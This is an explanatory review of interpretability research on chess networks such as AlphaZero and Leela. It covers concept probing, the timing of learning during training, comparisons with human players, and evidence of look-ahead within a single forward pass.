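Stockfish's hand-written term for king safety is an imperfect measure of how safe the king is. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson measured how much each hand-written term contributes to explaining an evaluation. King safety accounted for 8.6% of the variation in the hand-written evaluation but only 1.9% of the variation in the neural network's. The positions they inspected suggest that the network still gives weight to king safety, despite the lower figure. The hand-written term often exaggerated the danger when a queen or rook could attack the king immediately, and the network judged these attacks more realistically. The network seems to have found a better way to evaluate king safety that the hand-written term does not capture.

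Pálsson and Björnsson also state that the engine's hand-written terms together explain less than 50% of the variation in the network's scores. The contributions they list for the individual terms add up to about 75%, so the exact figure is uncertain. Either way, the hand-written terms leave a substantial part of the network's evaluation unexplained.

McGrath and colleagues used positions from human games but didn't ask the players what they saw in them. They point out that a grandmaster's assessment of a position is not equivalent to Stockfish's. A few of their labels record whether a capture on a particular square came next in the game, so they reflect a player's decision but not what the player perceived. Their list of concepts includes nothing like the chunks and templates of the psychological theories. The results show that AlphaZero's network contains information related to concepts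 that people have written into chess programs. Finding out how closely its representations resemble a master's perception would require labels from players.

Researchers outside DeepMind cannot repeat the original measurements exactly, because the company did not release the network's weights. McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second training run and found similar results. Other researchers have used open-source networks instead, including the large chess models in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023).

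Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues came closer to measuring human judgement in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They used positions that experts had chosen to illustrate six strategic themes, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away. They probed the 18-layer transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play without search. Their probes classified up to 85.7% of standard chess positions correctly, which would be 0.71 on McGrath and colleagues' scale if the data were balanced. Accuracy was highest in the early layers and typically fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15.

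Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers "drift toward alien representations". This goes further than their evidence, because information can become harder for a linear probe to recover without disappearing. They also tried a neural-network probe, and its accuracy fell with depth too. But it was less accurate than the simpler probes on every theme in standard chess, which suggests that it had too few examples to learn from.

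They also tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-rank pieces. Players rated above 2200 labelled the positions. Probes trained on standard chess were less accurate on them. Accuracy for knight outposts, for example, fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. The paper's summary gives the general drop as 10–20%, but its detailed results show drops of about 1 to 12 percentage points.

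Lomasov and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the network's reliance on memorised patterns. That would fit the pattern recogniser among the human baselines, which should do worse on unfamiliar boards. But the network may represent the themes slightly differently in Chess960, which a probe trained on standard positions would miss. New probes trained only on Chess960 did not restore the accuracy, though with only 40 positions per theme this is weak evidence that the information was absent. The labels also reflect what experts concluded when selecting clear examples of a theme, which may differ from what they would notice in the first few seconds.

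## The order in which AlphaZero learns chess concepts

McGrath and colleagues repeated their probing on checkpoints from throughout training to see when each concept could be read from the network. Piece values came first. Many other concepts and the standard openings followed within a fairly short period, and slow refinement took up most of the million training steps.

### What-when-where plots

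In each training step, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights once, using 4,096 positions from recent self-play games. McGrath and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each concept on every layer of many checkpoints. They call the resulting grid of scores a *what-when-where plot*, because it shows what the network has learned, when in training, and where among the layers. A simplified grid for one concept might look like this (the scores are invented):

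| Layer | 0 steps | 16,000 steps | 32,000 steps | 128,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The first column shows the untrained network. The top row stays the same because training doesn't change the input. All the probes use the same positions from human games, so a rise from one column to the next must come from a change in the network.

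For many concepts, the real scores stay low in every layer until about 32,000 training steps, then start to rise. The probe for Stockfish's total score improves substantially only after 16,000 steps and levels off at 128,000. The steps that McGrath and colleagues report for the probes mostly double each time (16,000, 32,000, 64,000, 128,000), so "about 32,000" is only a rough estimate.

Where a concept appears in the network's layers is a separate question from when the network learns it. In Hex, Lovering and colleagues found that patterns that could win the game immediately were clearest in the final layers, while patterns with only long-term value were clearest in the middle layers. They see a similar tendency in the chess plots, where check is clearest in later layers than material imbalance. But the Hex patterns all began to improve at around the same time in training, and they found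 no obvious progression from simple to complex.

Sandmann and colleagues report that as a position passes through the layers of Leela's network, the moves it favours shift from attacking towards protecting its own king. This shift happens within a single pass through the network, so it isn't evidence that the network learned to attack before it learned to defend.

### Predicting the value output from human concepts

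Probes can't date the learning of piece values very well. The input already shows which pieces are on the board, so a probe can recover each side's piece count even before training. What the network has to learn is that an extra rook usually wins the game. To find out when it learns this, McGrath and colleagues repeated their fit of concept scores to the value output, called a *value regression*, at each checkpoint:

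predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the concept scores for a position, and tanh maps the sum to a value between −1 and +1. Each fit of the weights w and the constant b used 100,000 positions. A larger weight for a concept means that the network's evaluation varies more with that concept when the others stay the same.

When the concepts were differences in piece counts, the weights approached the piece values in chess books after about 128,000 training steps. The researchers also used six of Stockfish's broader terms, rescaled to make the weights comparable. According to the preprint, material begins to matter at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 or later.

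The journal version gives earlier dates. In it, McGrath and colleagues report that the weights for material and space differ significantly from zero after only 2,000 training steps, and those for king safety, threats and mobility after 8,000. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility grow substantially only from about 32,000 steps. The preprint describes space as emerging late, which seems to conflict with the journal version. A weight can be statistically significant but too small to matter much, so the date depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. Both versions place most of the learning about material between 10,000 and 30,000 steps.

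A plausible reason material comes first is that early self-play games are close to random, and an extra queen helps in such games whatever else is happening. But an exposed king is a serious weakness only if the opponent knows how to attack it. King safety may also show up late in a weighted sum because its importance depends on other features, such as whether the queens are still on the board.

### The sudden appearance of standard openings

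For the first 25,000 training steps, the policy output gives roughly equal probability to all 20 of White's possible first moves. Then the two most popular human choices, 1.e4 and 1.d4 (moving the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares), gain probability quickly. The rise of 1.e4 takes about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training. Black's four main replies to it (c5, c6, e5 and e6) start with a combined probability of 20%, the same as if all 20 possible replies were equally likely. They reach 80% between 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

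Some moves gain probability only briefly. After 1.e4 e5, the probabilities of 2.d4 and 2.Nf3 both rise at first, but 2.d4 soon falls back and 2.Nf3 becomes the standard continuation. The network then refines its openings over hundreds of thousands of training steps.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network must value material and mobility before it can recognise a good opening. The timing fits, and the explanation makes sense: the benefit of a good first move shows up later in the game as active pieces or an extra pawn. But they didn't test it by interfering with the learning of one concept and checking whether the network then learned openings later.

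The full engine may also start to use a concept before the network learns it. Lovering and colleagues compared 21 checkpoints of their Hex program and found that it began to pass tests of a pattern before probes became better at detecting that pattern in the network. The program's search can find a winning reply that the policy output ranks low, and the network learns to predict that reply only later. If chess works the same way, what-when-where plots show when the network learned a concept, which may be some time after the engine began to use it.

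### Kramnik's reading of the games

Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the study, looked for differences in style between checkpoints. He read 100 games from each of three matches before he saw the other results.

| Match (training steps) | Result for the later version | Kramnik's main observation |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 against 32,000 | 100 wins | The earlier version misjudges material in complex positions and loses pieces in bad exchanges |
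| 32,000 against 64,000 | 79 wins, 20 draws, 1 loss | The later version judges king safety better, while the earlier one overestimates its own attacks |
| 64,000 against 128,000 | 52 wins, 20 draws, 8 losses | The later version is better at telling which attacks will succeed, and can accept a sacrifice and then defend |

(The last result adds up to only 80 games, although the paper gives 100 per match.)

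Kramnik's account agrees with the value regression, in which material also comes first and king safety later. The agreement is useful because he examined the network's play, while the regression used its evaluations. However, a single expert reading games without a fixed scoring scheme can easily find the order that chess teaching has led him to expect. Kramnik also thought the 64,000-step version was somewhat stronger in every respect, so king safety was the most visible change but not the only one.

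### Do tactics come before positional play?

Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero acquires tactical skill before positional skill. Tactics are short sequences that win material or give checkmate, while positional play aims at advantages that may take many moves to matter. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this order results from how AlphaZero searches. When the policy output spreads its probability over many moves, MCTS divides its simulations among them and can't search deeply. As training rules out the worst moves, the same number of simulations reaches deeper, and long-term plans become useful.

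To test the idea, Kramnik chose ten sharp, tactical openings and ten quiet, positional ones, all considered equal in opening theory. Checkpoints played 100 games from each opening, at about one second per move.

| Match and type of opening | Wins | Draws | Losses | Estimated Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 to 64,000, tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 32,000 to 64,000, positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
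| 64,000 to 128,000, tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 64,000 to 128,000, positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The gains are slightly larger in the tactical openings. With a draw counted as half a point, the 64,000-step version scored 89.1% in tactical openings and 87.7% in positional ones. With 1,000 games of each type, a gap of 1.4 percentage points could easily be chance. The gap in the second match, 70.6% against 67.0%, would be statistically significant if the games were independent, but games that start from the same ten positions are not independent.

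Draws are a bigger problem, because quiet openings produce more of them and every draw pulls the estimated Elo gain towards zero. Among games with a winner, the stronger version won a larger share in the positional openings in both matches, with 98% compared with 95% in the first and 91% compared with 81% in the second. The smaller Elo gains may therefore reflect how often quiet positions end in draws.

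The pattern over time doesn't support the idea either. If positional skill developed later, the gap should start to narrow in the second match, but it grows from 22 points to 29. McGrath and colleagues call the difference "marginal" and the evidence circumstantial.

### Why the timing depends on the training settings

A figure such as 32,000 steps is specific to one training setup. AlphaZero trains on its latest million self-play positions, which at the start all come from random games. Each step uses 4,096 positions, so training draws a million in fewer than 250 steps. The random games therefore soon stop mattering, and they don't explain why little changes for the first 25,000 steps.

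How often the network gets better games to train on probably matters more. AlphaZero replaces the network that generates its self-play games with the newest version every 1,000 steps, and the standard openings appear after 25 replacements. If the number of replacements determined the timing, replacing the network every 2,000 steps would delay the openings to about step 50,000. McGrath and colleagues expect the timing to depend on this interval, but they didn't test other values.

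The long period of refinement may also be partly due to the *learning rate*, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. It falls to a tenth of its previous value after 100,000, 300,000, 500,000 and 700,000 steps, so by the end it is 10,000 times smaller than at the start. The probe for Stockfish's total score levels off soon after the first cut, so the network may have been learning more slowly partly because each step changed it less.

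Another self-play program also improved little late in training. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) compared 28 successive measurements of the program's strength over 9.2 hours, and the average for the second half was only 3 Elo points higher than for the first. Whether a program appears to have stopped improving can depend on how it is tested. Between the first and last of three late checkpoints, the program's estimated rating rose by 16 points with 64 searches per move but fell by 52 with 400. Each estimate came from only 100 games, so either change could be due to chance.

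The timing of learning can change considerably even when the game stays the same. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a second training run of the Go program KataGo, with important bugs fixed and slightly less hardware. It passed the final strength of the earlier week-long run in little more than three days. The order of learning may be more stable than the speed. AlphaZero learned concepts in a similar order in runs with different random starting weights, but all of those runs used the same settings.

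### First moves in human history and in self-play

McGrath and colleagues compared AlphaZero's training with five centuries of recorded games. They measured the variety of White's first moves by *entropy*:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of games that begin with a particular move, or the probability that the policy output gives it. The entropy H is zero if everyone plays the same move, and log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits if all 20 moves are equally common. 2^H is the number of equally common moves that would give the same entropy.

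| | Entropy at the start | Entropy at the end | Equivalent number of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games, from 1400–1800 to the late 20th century | 0.33 bits | 1.87 bits | From 1.3 to 3.7 |
| AlphaZero, three training runs | 4.32 bits | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits | From 20 to about 7 or 8 |

Human players' first moves became more varied as they added 1.d4, 1.c4 and 1.Nf3 to the early favourite, 1.e4, while AlphaZero's became less varied during training. However, an untrained network knows nothing about chess and gives good and terrible moves equal probability, whereas the earliest recorded players already knew how to play. The human figure for 1400–1800 is also based on only 135 games.

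The final figures aren't directly comparable either. During self-play, AlphaZero adds random noise to the policy probabilities, and for the first 30 turns it chooses moves partly at random to make the games more varied. The policy output is trained on these games, so some of its remaining variety comes from the noise.

The human figures also describe a population, while each AlphaZero figure describes one network. If one player always opens with 1.e4 and another always with 1.d4, each player's first moves have an entropy of zero, but together they have an entropy of 1 bit. The openings played across a community can therefore become more varied even as individual players specialise more.

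Individual players do seem to specialise. Chowdhary, Iacopini and Battiston (2023), in *Quantifying human performance in chess*, analysed 123 million fast games by almost a million players on Lichess. They divided the players into four equal groups by rating and found that the weakest group used the widest variety of first moves as White. Among people who had played at least 3,000 games, variety also fell from their first thousand games to their third thousand. *Otter* (2026), which describes a program that predicts human moves, attributes the program's difficulty with low-rated players partly to their more variable choices.

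On this timescale, people's play becomes less varied, as AlphaZero's does. But beginners' play varies because they try different openings, while the untrained network's varies because it has no basis for choosing among moves. Strong players also narrow only part of their repertoire. Chowdhary and colleagues found that experts used fewer main openings than beginners but met more variations within them.

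### Four replies to the Ruy Lopez

The Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5. Black's traditional reply is 3…a6, which attacks the bishop with a pawn. Players long thought the Berlin Defence, 3…Nf6, was slightly worse, until Kramnik used it successfully at the highest level. Many players now consider the two moves equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and recorded the policy output's probabilities after a million steps:

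| Training run | 3…Nf6 (Berlin Defence) | 3…a6 | 3…Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

The runs differed in their random seeds, which determine the starting weights and other chance events in training. The training loop probably magnifies small early differences. Once the network gives one reply a higher probability, the search visits it more often, and the next round of training teaches the network to match those visits. Two equally good replies can then end up with very different probabilities.

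Each network strongly favours one reply, but across the four runs the Berlin Defence averages 49% and 3…a6 averages 45%. Four specialised networks thus make a varied population, much as specialised human players do. Two of the four runs ended with a preference for 3…a6, as people once had, so one run is not enough to conclude that AlphaZero rates the Berlin Defence higher or that it skipped this human stage.

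### What human players learn at each rating

McGrath and colleagues describe AlphaZero's early learning of material as consistent with how people begin. But beginners usually learn piece values from a teacher or a book, whereas AlphaZero has to infer them from the results of games. The order in which people learn chess concepts therefore partly reflects the order in which they are taught.

According to The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught*, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, AlphaGo Zero, went through a phase of greedily capturing stones, as most human beginners do. But it took longer than human novices to learn about *ladders*, a repeating diagonal pattern of attack and escape. Novices learn these quickly because they can see how the pattern will continue across the board.

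Researchers have measured the growth of opening knowledge more precisely than that of other chess knowledge. Chassy and Gobet recorded how far each game followed established theory before one player departed from it, and credited that player with knowing the moves up to that point.

| Level (Elo rating) | Average depth of opening knowledge (turns) | Estimated opening moves known |
|---|---|---|
| Class B (1600–1799) | 14.3 | 10,930 |
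| Class A (1800–1999) | 15.6 | 32,800 |
| Candidate master (2000–2199) | 16.7 | 59,044 |
| Master (2200–2399) | 18.0 | 98,410 |

The estimates in the last column assume that a player prepares one answer to each of three moves by the opponent at every turn. Depth rises by only about 1.25 turns per level, but the lines multiply so quickly that each level requires more new moves than the one before. This resembles AlphaZero's long refinement of its openings after a fast start. But even the weakest of these players are well past the beginner stage, so the data can't show whether people learn openings before or after king safety.

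Chassy and Gobet cite two questionnaires in which verbal chess knowledge explained 48% and 30% of the differences in skill. These results show that stronger players know more, but not what they learned first. In Küchelmann and colleagues' sorting task, intermediates and experts had similar results, which suggests that people learn to tell basic tactical motifs apart fairly early, but the task included no positional concepts.

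We may not even be able to assign each piece of knowledge a rating at which players acquire it. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) measured how often players at each rating blundered in common positions from games on an internet chess server. In some positions, stronger players blundered less often, as we would expect. In others, the blunder rate hardly changed with rating, and in a few, stronger players blundered more often. Improving players may pick up habits that usually help but mislead them in certain positions.

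Most of these studies compare different people at different ratings, whereas AlphaZero's checkpoints are the same network at different stages of training. The measurements also differ, because probes detect information inside a network and the human studies record choices and answers. *Maia-2* (2024) moves towards a common scale by using linear probes to measure how well a network recognises chess concepts when it is set to predict the moves of people at a given rating. But a network can predict a weak player's moves while representing things that the player doesn't notice, so its concepts are only indirect evidence about people.

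For now, we can compare the order in which AlphaZero and people learn chess concepts only loosely. Both learn about material early and keep refining their openings long after learning the basics. The evidence doesn't establish a shared order for king safety, mobility, tactics and positional play. To look for one, researchers would need to follow beginners over time and test them and AlphaZero's checkpoints on the same positions, each testing a single concept. They would also need to match learners with checkpoints by playing strength, since a training step has no human equivalent.

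## Look-ahead inside a single pass of a chess network

A probe could detect from AlphaZero's activations whether the opponent threatened mate in one, but it could not show whether the network used that information to choose a move. Researchers have since changed activations in Leela's T82 network and measured the effect on its policy output to test what information it uses. In many tactical positions, the network's choice of move depends on information about moves that would come later.

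### A knight sacrifice on g6

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner and colleagues, illustrates the methods with a puzzle. White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The solution is three moves long, counting each side's moves separately. The sacrifice makes sense only because of the rook move, so a person who finds the sacrifice has probably looked ahead. A network might find it without representing the rook move, having learned that knight sacrifices near a king often work.

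Because the policy output scores each move from the squares where it starts and ends, Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve. If so, the activations on h4 should affect the choice of the knight move, even though the rook has not moved there yet.

They tested this with *activation patching*. They ran the puzzle through the network and recorded the probability of the knight move. Then they made a small change on h6 that spoiled the sacrifice and ran the altered board. They then ran the original puzzle again, but replaced the 768 numbers for one square in one layer with the corresponding numbers from the altered run. If the knight move became much less likely, the original numbers had carried information the network needed.

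Some alterations spoil a sacrifice for an obvious reason, such as a new pawn that attacks the landing square. To avoid these, the researchers kept alterations that made Leela's network stop choosing the correct move but barely changed the output of a much smaller network with 390,000 weights.

Each layer of Leela's network carries information between squares through 24 parallel *attention heads*. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, which set how much information each square receives from each of the 64 squares. In *attention ablation*, the experimenter sets some of these weights to zero. The most interesting weight here is the one that sets how much information g6 receives from h4.

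The third method, a *bilinear probe*, tests whether the activations reveal where the third move will land. Given the first move's landing square t, the probe scores every square y:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

Here h_y and h_t are the activations on squares y and t. Training adjusts the constant c and the matrices U and V, each of which reduces 768 numbers to 32. The dot means multiplying the two lists of 32 numbers pair by pair and adding the results. In the puzzle, t is g6, and the probe is right if the square h4 gets the highest score. An attention head compares squares in much the same way.

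### Results from 22,500 puzzles

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning move. They kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved, that were difficult for the small network, and in which the opponent's reply was easy to predict.

They measured effects in *log odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct first move. A fall of 1.5 in log odds lowers a probability of 50% to 18%.

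| Experiment | Result for the third move's landing square | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the square in layer 10 | Average fall of 1.88, equivalent to 50% becoming 13% | Average fall of 0.55 for whichever other square mattered most, apart from the altered square and the first landing square |
| Ablating the weight that links it to the first landing square, in one head | Fall of more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | Much smaller effect from ablating the head's other 4,095 weights together |
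| Ablating the flow of information out of the square, in heads that match the moving piece | Fall of at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles | Little effect in heads that match other pieces |
| Predicting the square with a bilinear probe | 92% correct after layer 12 | 15% correct on a network with random weights |

In the knight puzzle, the most important square changed from h6 in an early layer to h4 in a middle layer and g6 in a late one. The averages over all puzzles followed the same pattern. Head 12 in layer 12 (layers are numbered from 0 to 14) seems to help carry information from the third move's square back to the first move's. The ablated weight has a remarkably large effect for one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network.

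The experiment with piece-specific heads concerns what follows the third move. Jenner and colleagues found 29 heads whose attention follows the paths of rooks, 27 for bishops and 22 for knights. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could compute which squares it would attack from there. The researchers stopped these heads from carrying information out of the square where the third move lands, except to the square the piece had come from. They used only puzzles with solutions longer than three moves, so that there was still something to work out after the third.

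Guessing at random among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time. The probe on the random network may have reached 15% by learning, for example, that the third move often lands near the enemy king. The rise to 92% has to come from Leela's training.

These results are good evidence that the network uses information about a future move, but weaker evidence that it works out the line step by step. It could instead have learned the knight sacrifice and the rook mate as a single pattern, which would also make h4 important and easy to predict. The rook heads count somewhat against this explanation, because the network seems to treat a rook that will arrive on h4 much like one already on the board.

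The selection of puzzles also limits the conclusion. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. When the two squares differed, most effects were weaker, and ablating the key weight in layer 12 had less effect than ablating the head's other weights. The head may therefore specialise in sacrifices. The results also do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

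### Longer solutions and alternative lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended these experiments to solutions of five and seven moves. He labelled each puzzle by the squares where the pieces land. The knight puzzle is labelled 112 because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands elsewhere. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares.

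The head in layer 12 mattered most in 112 puzzles. In 123 puzzles, no single head had a strong effect. The layer 12 head also mattered more when the solution ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more when it did not. The network therefore doesn't seem to apply one general look-ahead procedure equally to every position.

The importance of the fifth move depended on the moves just before it. Patching the fifth move's destination square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent captures the piece that made the third move and the fifth move lands on a new square. It had almost no effect in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move captures the piece the opponent has just moved. Cruz found a similar order of importance for the third move and, less consistently, for the seventh. This suggests the network reuses some of its mechanisms further along a line.

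Cruz concludes that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead, but the evidence is weaker for moves further ahead. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect. In one set of puzzles where all but the first two moves land on different squares, a probe predicted the seventh move's square only slightly better than it did on a random network.

Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which the network divided its probability between two first moves, giving each at least 30%. After each first move, it gave high probability to the next two moves. Patching the square where one line's first move lands made the other line's first move more likely, and patching the square where the third move lands often did the same. The network therefore represents more than one possible line. The head in layer 12 seemed to process each line separately, passing little information between them.

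This doesn't show that the network weighs one line against the other, because the policy probabilities have to add up to 1. If two moves start at 50% each and an intervention lowers only the second move's log odds by 1, the second falls to 27% and the first automatically rises to 73%. Cruz also acknowledges that his experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Reading a move from every layer

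Sandmann and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) asked what move the network would play if it stopped after an earlier layer. They used a *logit lens*, which passes the activations from a middle layer to the policy output and switches off the contributions of all later layers. Leela's network rescales its activations in every layer, so they kept the later rescaling steps to put the activations in the form that the policy output requires.

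They then ran a tournament between the resulting players, each of which chose its most probable move:

| Layer read | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before layer 0 | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Full network | 2268 |

Playing strength rises quickly over the early layers, changes little in the middle layers and rises sharply at the final layer. The final layer adds 598 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 97% against the player built from the layer before it. Versions of these players that competed against other programs on Lichess showed a similar pattern.

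One of their examples uses the same idea as the knight puzzle with the colours reversed. Black sacrifices a knight on g3, a pawn takes it, and a rook mates on h6. At layer 6, the lens ranks the knight move first with 27%. At layers 9 and 10, it ranks first a queen check that only loses the queen. At layer 12, it gives 52% to the rook move, which is correct only at the end of the solution. The full network gives the knight move 88%.

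Sandmann and colleagues interpret the rook move as a separate positional idea, but it could also be a side effect of the method. The activations on h6 may contain information about the third move, which the lens converts into support for playing that move immediately. Training never required the middle layers to produce a move. The steady rise in rating shows that their outputs are meaningful overall, but an individual output may not be a move the network was about to play.

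### Solutions that disappear before the output

In 8,648 puzzles, the correct first move was the top choice at some middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They selected them with filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, and the same procedure gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They also required the full network to find the player's later moves after the earlier ones had been played. Forgotten puzzles also occur with other Leela networks.

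About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and 77% of the correct first moves give check. The network instead chose a quiet move in 68% of cases. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those take only three moves.

A middle layer might reach the right move by luck or through a simple bias toward checks. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found similar patterns with smaller effects. Bilinear probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

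They also looked at 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still favoured the solution. Ablating the key weight in layer 12 removed the solution from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they ablated the head's other 4,095 weights. At least some of these solutions therefore depended on information about the third move. In 63.4% of all forgotten puzzles, the solution was still in first place after the final layer's attention step and lost it in the calculation that follows.

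To find out which kinds of moves the later layers make more probable, the researchers used Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation terms. For each legal move, they calculated how much the move changed a term such as king safety, then averaged the changes, weighted by the policy probabilities. If a policy gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to a move that worsens it by 40, the average is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = +2. By this measure, the policy shifted in the later layers from attack towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

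*Steering* tested whether this preference helped cause the forgetting. Sandmann and colleagues found the direction in the network's activations that would make it favour moves reducing the opponent's threats. At layer 13, they moved the activations the opposite way, by half their average size. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that they had not used to choose the setting. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%. It solved 519 puzzles that it had failed before, but failed 129 that it had solved. Changes in random directions helped much less.

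This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the errors. But 98.3% of the forgotten solutions begin with a capture, check or sacrifice, so almost any push towards such moves should help. To test this objection, the researchers compared the safety terms with 27 other Stockfish terms. Three of the four safety terms worked better than their link with captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves would predict. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than restore solutions the network had already found.

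Another possible explanation is that training taught the network to prefer the quiet moves in these positions. Leela's policy output learns to match the visit counts of a search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on every forgotten puzzle. The correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the training target would have favoured the solution.

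The final layer is still useful overall, as its 598 rating points show. It seems to have learned a preference that works in most positions and to apply it in some where it fails. Sandmann and colleagues also measured how much external search the engine needs to correct the error:

| Search limit (positions) | Forgotten puzzles solved using the final layer's policy | Using the second-to-last layer's policy |
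|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The first row has a zero because of how the puzzles were selected. In the other rows, a fairly small search usually finds the solution, although the final layer's policy slows the search down.

### Does the look-ahead amount to minimax?

To perform minimax on even a few branches, a network would need not only information about future moves but also a way to compare the opponent's replies and value the player's move by the opponent's best reply.

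The experiments so far are poorly suited to detecting this comparison. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles with a predictable reply, and Cruz and Sandmann and colleagues used similar filters for most of their work. When Black's only reply to the knight sacrifice is to take the knight, there is nothing to compare. Patching the opponent's landing square had little effect when it differed from the player's squares. Cruz's probes could still predict the opponent's moves, so the network contains information about them, but it is unclear how it uses that information.

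Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how Leela's newer BT4 network processes competing first moves in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. For each part of the network, they trained a substitute that breaks that part's computation into thousands of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along a rank. The researchers then removed features one at a time and measured the effect on each move's probability.

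Lin and colleagues listed the 100 features with the most influence on each of the two most likely moves. On average, 7.05% of all the features on the two lists appeared on both, or about 13 features. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by an average of 67.1%, but those for the competing move by only 1.8%. They describe this as parallel reasoning.

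Processing first moves separately is compatible with minimax, which also computes a value for each move before choosing the highest. The policy output could make that choice by turning the scores into probabilities. Evidence is missing for the earlier step of finding the opponent's best reply to each move.

Some of the errors are hard to reconcile with even a shallow minimax search. A search one move deep would find every mate in one, but BT4 missed about 0.4% of 20,000 such puzzles. In one position that Lin and colleagues analysed, it gave a probability of 28.8% to a checkmating queen move and 35.8% to a pawn capture. When they removed White's pawn on g2, which had no part in the mate, the probability of the queen move rose to 91.7%. They traced the error to features concerned with defence.

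The value output raises a similar problem. Under minimax, a position is worth as much as the best move available in it. In one forgotten puzzle from Sandmann and colleagues, Black can sacrifice the queen and mate on the next move. The network gave Black an 8.3% chance of winning before the sacrifice and 99.3% after it. Comparing the available moves and passing back the highest value would have given both positions nearly the same score. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the network's chosen move. The same network could therefore provide the information needed to correct its choice, but only if the moves were played and the network was run again on the resulting positions, as the external search does.

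None of these studies shows a network comparing values across branches and passing them back within a single pass. They support the narrower claim that the network represents future moves along one favoured line, and sometimes along two or more lines that it processes largely separately. They don't rule out that it also compares replies. A better test would use positions where a move has two plausible replies, one worth +3 to the player and the other −5, and then alter the board to change one value at a time. Under minimax, raising the +3 reply to +5 should make no difference, because the opponent would still choose the −5 reply. Raising the −5 reply to +1 should make the move much more attractive. A network that merely added up the prospects of each line would respond to both changes.

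### Quiet moves and familiar solutions in human play

The preference for quiet moves resembles the way many weaker players overlooked the winning exchange of a strong bishop in de Groot's position A. Those players apparently never considered the exchange, whereas in a forgotten puzzle the network ranks the correct move first in a middle layer and then ranks another move above it.

Experts can also miss a good move because another one comes to mind first. In 2008, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet published experiments with positions that had two winning solutions. One was the smothered mate, a famous sequence in which a queen sacrifice allows a knight to mate a king trapped by its own pieces. The other was shorter but less familiar. Many experts found the smothered mate but missed the shorter solution. They found it much more often when a small change to the position made the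 smothered mate impossible.

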